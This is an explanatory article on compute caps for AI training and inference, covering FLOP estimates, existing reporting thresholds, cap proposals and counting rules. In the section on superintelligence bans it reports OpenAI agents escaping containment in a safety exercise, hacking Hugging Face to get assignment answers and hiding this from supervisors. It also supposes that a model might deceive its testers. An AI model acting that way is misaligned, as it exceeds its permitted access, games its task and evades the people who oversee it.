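# Legal caps on AI training and inference compute

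## What compute is, and how the law uses it today

A compute cap is a law that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or to run an AI system faster than a set rate. None of the best-known AI statutes contains such a limit, but several rely on the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers must report to a regulator. Proposals for caps use the same units and much of the same counting method.

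Advocates of caps mostly worry about a runaway, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability grows faster than people's ability to understand or stop it. They fear this would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. But superintelligence could also arrive slowly and under supervision, and a runaway could stall well short of it. Computation matters to both because nobody knows how to build or run a capable model without a lot of it, and because it happens on expensive chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. Most advocates propose a cap as a backstop in case liability and safety rules fail.

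### Totals and rates

"Compute" here means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, though engineers also use the word for the hardware. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

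The difference between a total and a rate matters when drafting a law. A limit on training applies to total compute, so a developer with few chips can still reach it by training for longer. Running a model for longer does not bring a developer closer to a limit on inference, because that limit applies to the rate of compute.

Training produces a model. A language model starts as a large set of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. During training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Inference means running the finished model. A user supplies a prompt, and the model produces output token by token while its parameters stay the same.

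The arithmetic of both is simple enough to do by hand. Predicting one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections during training takes about 4 more. Training compute C therefore comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, repeats included. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the example of 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which makes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the active number.

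Inference needs only the first 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the model in that example will have used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three trillion tokens. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a widely used system's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

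Regulators took an interest in training compute because of an empirical pattern that researchers call scaling laws. When developers raise parameters, data and compute together, the model's loss (its average prediction error on text it has not seen) falls along a smooth curve. In 2022 a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla fitted one such curve, L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28. The 1.69 is error that remains at any scale, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grow. The study concluded that developers should raise N and D in about equal proportion, which in practice meant some 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training compute (C) is about 120 × N², so ten times the compute can train a model about 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. A run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens,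 and a run of 10^27 would train one of about 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion.

Ability improves less smoothly with compute than loss does. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but that gives a regulator limited comfort, because in many dangerous tasks partial success also counts as failure.

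Compute is also only one of the inputs to a model's ability. Better methods produce more ability from the same number of operations, so a newer model can outperform an older one while using less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The group thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute over its whole development, including experiments.

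### From FLOP to chips

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another, and 40% of the theoretical speed is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. So 100,000 H100s deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

and need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^27 FLOP. The other rows below follow from the same assumptions, with a round rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

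| Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 2.9 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 29 days | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 290 days | $1.4 billion |

Newer chips and lower numerical precision both shorten these times. Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which cuts the 290 days to about 116. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

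For inference, the useful conversion is from chips to FLOP per second. The same 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Serving one user 100 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 2% of a single chip's peak.

Outsiders use the training calculation to estimate compute figures that companies do not publish. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at 2.1 × 10^25, which implies that the chips averaged about a third of full speed.

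### The largest training runs of 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Info Data reports Epoch AI's estimate as almost 10^27 FLOP, more than 50 million times what GPT-1 took in 2018. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI training). Nvidia's chief executive said they were Grace Blackwell chips. By the conversion above, that many Blackwell chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in a little under four months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, had earlier told Transformer that a run of this size would need at least 200,000 GPUs, which would be about right for H100s running for five months.

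GPT-4 passed 10^25 in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model over 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. Its successor Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, held the record until Astra reached 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Growth since Grok-3 looks slower, since a fivefold annual rate would have put the record above 5 × 10^27 by the time Astra came out. Part of the gap may be error in the estimates, and part may be because developers chose to spend more of their compute on experiments and inference.

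Hardware is not limiting the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest one in December 2025 could already complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. That is over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month. Nvidia's chief executive described 400,000 GPUs as the next step after Astra. If they are also Blackwells, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

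Of the three training-run sizes that recur in this debate, 10^25 FLOP has become ordinary. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above it and could not rule out another 22. A run of 10^26 FLOP still indicates a large developer, though Epoch AI's projected trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A run of 10^27 FLOP is roughly at the frontier.

Public estimates of training compute are only approximate. When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of its model, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in the group's test on models of known size. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, puts the possible error for indirect estimates as a whole as high as a factor of 30. Half of the models in her data have no estimate, and most of those are frontier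 models. The companies have the numbers because they need them for regulatory filings, but nobody outside those companies and a few regulators can say with confidence whether any model has already passed 10^27.

### Compute in existing law

Four measures have written a training-compute figure into AI law in the United States and the European Union.

| Measure | Figure | What it triggers | Status |
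|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, share safety-test results, report on the security of model weights | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | Adopted 2024; these duties apply from August 2025 |
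| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | Signed September 2025, effective January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |

Every figure in the table is a reporting threshold. Exceeding it triggers duties but is not prohibited. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California has to publish documents and report incidents, and the same duties apply at 10^27 or 10^28. In Europe, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer may contest before the Commission. The two state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

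The executive order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. This hardware threshold came closest of these measures to regulating a rate, but it too required only a report.

New York came closest to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban depended on risk, not the amount of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and left a law similar to California's.

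The arguments for compute thresholds do not by themselves justify caps. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best available first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it with the cloud provider, and it rises with cost, so a threshold leaves out small firms. They also call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for danger, and they conclude that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take. They accept precautions triggered by a compute threshold, provided regulators can lift them once a model turns out to be harmless.

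A cap uses the same number to prohibit models rather than to trigger oversight. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer loses some staff time, but a cap would prevent the model from being built, so nobody would find out whether it was harmless. Regulators can test a dangerous model just above a threshold and revise the threshold afterwards, while a dangerous model just below a cap is legal unless another rule prohibits it. People who accept Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds can therefore reject caps without contradiction. To support a cap, they would also need to believe that some harms would come too fast, or last too long, for testing after the fact to help.

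### From threshold to cap

Calls for a limit came before the thresholds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter defined its limit by naming a model rather than an amount of compute. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine that six months was far too little. He asked for a compute cap in nearly its present form: a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, lowered over the years as algorithms improve.

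Governments have adopted compute as a measure but have not banned training above a set amount. The US executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act of 2024 both set thresholds in operations, and required developers above them only to provide information and take care. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take precautions against catastrophic harm before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. That objection applies at least as strongly to a cap on compute.

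Detailed proposals for caps followed in 2025. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on both training and inference, with the training limit at 10^27 FLOP. Later that year, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement with a ceiling a thousand times lower. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement set no compute figure, but such a prohibition needs a measurable threshold, and most proposals use compute. By 2026, state legislation also dealt with limits on compute, with California's SB 27 addressing the share of compute that companies use for AI research and development.

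## Why a cap is meant as a backstop and other rules draw the main line

A regulator cannot tell whether an AI system is dangerous from the amount of compute that went into it. Compute is rough evidence of what the system can do, which is itself rough evidence of the harm it might cause. Anthony Aguirre, who has written the fullest proposal for a cap, calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" in *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He still wants a cap to prevent a runaway, but he leaves almost every other danger to liability law and licensing.

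### A proxy for a proxy

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that builds language models, treats the two sources of error separately. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research lab. Hooker thought compute thresholds in their existing form were likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

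Compute is only a loose guide to capability because cleaner data, fine-tuning, access to tools and new architectures all make models more capable without a matching rise in compute. The primer's best-known example is Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many. The gap in training compute was smaller, about fivefold, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Llama took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon roughly 4 × 10^24, so a cap set between those figures would forbid the worse model and allow the better one.

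Capability is also a loose guide to risk, which depends on the training data, the safeguards and the people using the model. Biological models are the clearest example. *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, lists the compute thresholds in US federal rules. The 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A Treasury rule that restricts American investment in Chinese AI uses 10^25 and 10^24 respectively for its prohibitions. Both sets of drafters thought biological models were more dangerous for their size. The order's thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 and the Treasury rule's by a factor of 10, and both factors seem to be little more than guesses.

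Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who are corporate lawyers, conclude that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also expect it to distort research, because developers might abandon compute-heavy designs for purely legal reasons, or stop training at the threshold and release a model that makes more errors than it should. A developer with a fixed compute budget can choose a smaller model and train it fully, so half-finished models seem unlikely. The worry about cutting training short is more plausible for safety training. If fine-tuning counts toward the total, as it does in Aguirre's scheme, a developer close to the cap has a reason to do less of it.

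The same two lawyers reject the alternative of a test with several qualitative parts because they think it would create too much uncertainty for developers. They accept that the law needs a bright line and want to base it on a better quantity, but they do not name one.

### Measuring before the model exists

A developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. By then the developer has spent the money and wants to use the model, and the weights can be stolen or carelessly leaked, with no way to recall them. Aguirre therefore thinks it is dangerous to build systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe. A developer can, however, estimate compute before building the model, because someone has to reserve the chips in advance.

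Testing a prototype is enough for most products. A car company, for example, can crash one without endangering anyone outside the test track. It may not be enough for a model that could start a runaway, because the developer may already be using the model for AI research during the tests.

The tests are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), loss of control and even the ability to help with weapons "lack agreed evaluation methods". The framework would leave the US government's AI testing centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to evaluate.

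This makes compute available at the right time, but no more accurate as a measure of danger. How much accuracy matters depends on the rule's purpose. An agency that licenses hundreds of models, most of them useful, will do a lot of damage with a crude measure, and it can usually correct its mistakes after release. A prohibition on something that might happen once and could not be undone has to apply early and leave little room for dispute. If the limit is high, it also affects few developers. Aguirre divides AI development along these lines, calling for crisp definitions of what the law prohibits, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and strong institutions with room for judgement to manage the rest.

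### An invented example

Suppose a regulator could see every large model that developers planned to train over the next few years and knew which ones would be too dangerous to control. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Training compute | Planned models | Dangerous ones | Harmless models blocked per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 40 | 4 | 9 |
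| 10^25 to 10^26 | 200 | 4 | 49 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 600 | 3 | 199 |

Of the 16 dangerous models, a cap at 10^27 blocks five, along with five harmless models. A cap at 10^26 blocks nine dangerous models and 41 harmless ones, and a cap at 10^25 blocks 13 dangerous models and 237 harmless ones. Only a cap at 10^24 blocks all 16 dangerous models, and it also blocks 834 harmless ones.

How low to set the cap depends on R, the ratio of the harm from missing a dangerous model to the harm from losing a harmless one. Lowering the cap across another row is worth it when R is larger than the figure in the last column. If R is 20, the cap should be 10^26, and if R is 1,000, it should be 10^24 or lower.

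Suppose that licensing and testing would stop four out of five of the dangerous models below 10^27 anyway. A lower cap then adds protection only against the remaining fifth, so the bottom three figures in the last column rise fivefold, to 45, 245 and 995. The best cap moves back up to 10^27 at R = 20, but narrowly stays at 10^24 at R = 1,000.

Above 10^27, licensing may achieve much less, because a very capable model might deceive its testers or already be helping to build its successor. But even if licensing worked equally well there, the figure in the top row would rise only to 5, and a cap at 10^27 would still be worth having at R = 20.

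So the case for a high cap assumes that the share of dangerous models rises steeply with compute and that ordinary rules work tolerably well below the cap. The example also leaves out that some developers whose projects were blocked would instead train a smaller model just under the cap, which would add projects to the row below it.

### Aguirre's four measures

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes caps along with three other measures: compute accounting, stricter liability and tiered regulation. Accounting comes first because the others use its figures. A standards body would define how to count compute, and developers would report the figures for every model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. The caps on training and inference would be a hundred times higher than these reporting thresholds.

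Liability would constrain developers more often than the cap would. Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, and a highly intelligent general system that cannot act without a person is easier to contain. For systems with all three properties, he proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so any party responsible for the system could be made to pay for all of the harm and then recover shares from the others. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

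A developer could escape strict liability through a safe harbour, a condition that returns it to ordinary, fault-based liability. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a system qualifies if it is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe and controllable. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, a documented argument with evidence. Another safe harbour, for low compute, would require only credible estimates of the compute used. Compute is as poor a proxy for danger here as elsewhere, but errors matter less because the developer of a dangerous small model would still be liable for negligence.

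Aguirre starts with liability partly because legislators can change it quickly. He points out that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Once a proper regulator exists, complying with its rules would become the safe harbour. Those rules would sort systems into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
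| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with controls such as a permanent off-switch |
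| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Compute appears only in the last row. In the other rows, the tier depends on what the system can do, which an official has to judge. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, as strong only in intelligence. He counts OpenAI's o3, from 2025, as strong in intelligence. A model with o3's ability and GPT-4's breadth that also carries out long tasks unsupervised would be in RT-3, so the leading AI agents of 2026 probably belong there. Their developers would need permission to train them even if the models were far below the cap.

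The scheme is unclear about which models the cap covers. The table in the appendix applies RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean that the cap affects only systems already in RT-3. The main text, however, limits the compute behind any AI output. A weather model that exceeded the cap would be illegal under the main text but legal under the narrower reading of the table. The narrower reading would exempt more systems that are harmless, but it would bring back the argument about capability that a cap is supposed to avoid.

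### A low cap as the main rule

Some people who want caps would rely mainly on the cap because they do not trust other rules to work below it. This approach dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

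They chose such low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting limits too high could do enormous harm. In the invented example, they set R very high. They also reject the assumption that licensing would catch most of what a high cap lets through. They think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so a licensing agency would have no reliable test to apply.

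Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause great disruption unless the limit is "quite low". The disagreement is over whether liability and licensing can manage such systems, and for how long. It is also partly political. Aguirre endorses another plan, *A Narrow Path*, that would put all frontier development under a single international body, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan does.

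A low cap restricts a lot of ordinary AI work. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that took four to five times the permitted compute. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $14,000, which universities and small companies can easily afford, so the coalition enforcing the agreement would have to approve a great deal of ordinary work. Compute is poorly suited to this kind of routine sorting. The MIRI researchers accept these restrictions because they expect the alternative to be extinction, but someone who thinks extinction unlikely will find them much harder to justify.

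Better algorithms would make models below this cap more capable, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that advances toward superintelligence.

### Banning superintelligence by definition

Other legislators have tried to ban dangerous systems directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a similar British bill targets systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective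 relevant human authorities".

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues that if a law defines the forbidden system by the catastrophe it leads to, nobody can apply the law until the catastrophe has happened, and extinction would leave no one to enforce it. She wants laws to prohibit specific precursors instead, as nuclear agreements do.

The objection would defeat a ban on "any AI that causes human extinction", but neither bill is written that way. Both refer to what a system is able to do, and a court can hear evidence about that before any extinction occurs.

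A narrower version of the objection does apply to them. A developer planning a training run cannot know whether the result will fall under the definition, which is a problem for a law with prison sentences. No one can safely demonstrate that a system is able to disempower humanity, so prosecutors would have to argue from indirect evidence, most of it held by the defendant.

Human performance is easier to test, but which systems a rule covers depends heavily on its wording. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, along with systems that could easily be modified to do so. Many models on sale in 2026 arguably meet that description. Requiring that a system beat people in most domains is a stricter test, although lawyers would still have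 to agree on a list of domains.

The American bill also covers precursors, so Hernandez's objection applies less to it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three "superintelligence precursor characteristics": helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar presented these as grounds for a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. On its page *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI says the British text it drafted would also monitor and restrict precursors.

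A ban based on precursors to superintelligence could take effect before superintelligence exists, but some precursors have already appeared. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their actions from their human supervisors. A ban triggered by any deception of humans would therefore cover existing products, while one triggered only by a greater degree of deception would need a scale and a test, and evaluators have not agreed on either. Hernandez's suggestions, which include autonomous replication and systematic deception, have the same problem.

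Her nuclear examples support compute caps more than she acknowledges. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Both are amounts of an input that an inspector can weigh before anyone has built a bomb, and compute is the closest equivalent in AI. She dismisses compute caps as blunt proxies that company lawyers would learn to work around, and she has a point, because plutonium is tied much more closely to bombs than FLOP is to dangerous models. But regulators enforcing a capability threshold would have no measurement as direct as weighing plutonium.

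The American bill's drafters seem to have run into the same difficulty. Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department is staffed and has written its rules. This pause has to work from the first day, and it uses a compute threshold. Stan reports that the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations.

### What a high cap lets through

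A cap at 10^27 FLOP probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since no public estimate puts an OpenAI model of that period above that limit. Much of what people fear from AI, including cyberattacks, help with weapons and mass unemployment, could come from models under such a cap. Aguirre concedes that his limits might still allow "some powerful and dangerous systems".

AI systems that use less compute than a cap allows can still cause harm. This is a reason to have other rules, and it counts against the cap only if the cap makes those rules less likely. A household circuit breaker trips at 15 or 20 amps to keep the wiring from catching fire, but a small fraction of one amp can kill a person. Electricians install a separate, far more sensitive device to protect people, in addition to the breaker.

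A more serious worry is that a cap could give false comfort, which was one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. A company could advertise that its model is within the legal limit, and voters could mistake the limit for a safety standard. The liability rules in Aguirre's scheme partly address this. Staying under the cap does not by itself protect a developer from strict liability, because the safe harbour for low compute ends at a tenth of the cap or lower. A developer between that threshold and the cap has to show that its system is safe, or at least weak, narrow or passive. Otherwise, the developer is strictly liable for any harm the system causes.

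This works only if the liability rules exist. A president could, within days, ask companies to stop training above a certain size, and Aguirre's example of how to introduce his scheme begins with such a request. An agency able to judge safety cases would take years to set up. In the meantime, a country could easily have a cap and little else, and legislators who believed the cap had dealt with superintelligence might feel no hurry about the rest. The simplest protection is to put strict liability in the same statute as the cap. Aguirre thinks legislators could do this at once, without waiting for detailed technical standards.

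## The training cap: what is counted and where the limit is set

A limit of 10^27 FLOP means little until the law defines which calculations count toward it. For a model trained from scratch on human writing, the developer calculates the total by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. But many developers now start from an older model, add text that a second model wrote, have a third model grade the results, and discard the attempts that fail. In the example below, the total for one small model is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP on a narrow count and 3.1 × 10^26 on a wide one, nearly 500 times as much. The lowest and highest caps in the main proposals differ by a factor of 1,000, so the counting rules matter almost as much as where the cap is set.

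### Tracing what went into a model

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre bases his counting rule on what he calls the compute causal graph. For any output of an AI system, such as an answer or a piece of code, the graph contains every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed that output. This includes the inference that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If another AI model wrote some of the data, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on back through any models that generated its data. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the material. Doubtful cases count, because a developer needs a clear reason to leave out an earlier computation that could have had an effect.

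If G(M) is the set of computations behind a model M, then its training compute is

C(M) = sum of FLOP(x) over every computation x in G(M)

Because G(M) is a set, each computation counts once. A developer who uses the same older model to write training data and to grade answers adds that model's training compute only once. A thousand copies of one model working together also have a single training total, and only a limit on inference would restrain them.

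The main text of Keep the Future Human applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to the combined training compute of everything used to produce an output, not to each training run. Suppose a company builds an agent from two unrelated models, each trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Each model is legal alone, but if one plans the work and the other writes the code, every output depends on 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP of training, so the agent is illegal.

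The rule also limits families of models. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train each new model, partly on text generated by its predecessor. The fifth model in the series has a cumulative total of 10^27 FLOP and the sixth exceeds the cap, although no single run came close. A limit on single runs would let the series continue indefinitely. This is a good reason to count the compute used to train a model's ancestors, since advocates want a cap mainly to stop AI systems from improving AI systems.

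Read literally, though, the definition is unworkable. If a developer's copy of the web included a single unedited page by GPT-6 Astra, whose training took nearly 10^27 FLOP, that page would use up almost the whole cap before training began. The same would happen if Astra wrote part of the training program and an engineer accepted it unchanged. Aguirre does not define a significant change. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidelines for counting compute, but thinks they are less precise than his and leave more out.

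A statute would need cut-offs. For text, a date would settle many cases, because writing that provably existed before a date such as September 2021 would need no tracing. For later text, the law could ignore a model's output if it made up a tiny share of the data and the developer had not sought it out. Code is harder because a few lines can matter a great deal, and AI-written training code is close to the centre of people's fears about a runaway. It is hard to see a clean rule that counts the dangerous cases but leaves out an engineer's use of autocomplete.

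### Fine-tuning

Under Aguirre's rule, a fine-tuned model's total is the base model's compute plus the compute for the fine-tuning and its data. European law is similar. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, and that a recital includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. The 2023 American executive order had no such wording, so a developer could arguably have trained a model to just under 10^26 operations and then continued training it under the name of fine-tuning. California's SB 1047 would have left a similar gap, because it counted fine-tuning only when the base model was already over the threshold.

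Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the cap once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the base model, whether in one run or several. They want to catch retraining presented as fine-tuning without burdening the many people who do ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. At the end of 2024, the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

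They derive the 15% from the Chinchilla study. Losses in that study scatter by about 1%, so an observer needs to see a fall of about 2% to be confident that a model has really improved. They assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute.

This derivation is weak support for the 15% threshold, which is administratively convenient but a poor indicator of when new abilities appear. On the Chinchilla curve, 1.69 of the loss remains however much compute a developer adds. At 10^25 FLOP, the total loss is about 1.85. Another 15% of compute lowers that by roughly 0.2%, and a 2% reduction would take nearly six times the compute. The derivation also underestimates well-chosen fine-tuning, which can achieve much more than general training with the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method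 that drastically improved performance on practical tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute.

It still suits a cap fairly well, because it leaves a developer at the limit some room for safety training. The developer of a 10^27 FLOP model could add up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the true maximum 1.15 × 10^27. Nobody knows to within 15% where the cap should be, so the excess hardly matters. The allowance must cover the total of successive runs, though, or developers could fine-tune by 14% again and again.

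### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The student needs less compute than it would to learn from scratch, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA, distilled from a small Llama model, took a fiftieth of the compute. In a more direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction of only two and a half times. From results like these, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about ten times.

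A student can also outperform its teacher. In one experiment with kickstarting, a related technique in which trained agents guide a new one, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then beat that agent's final performance by 42%.

Under a reporting threshold, a developer could train a huge teacher model in private, never release it, and sell a student model whose own training used little compute. A cap makes this harder because an oversized teacher is itself illegal, so the plan works only if regulators don't find the teacher. Regulators would still have to decide how to treat students of legal teachers and students of teachers trained before the law existed.

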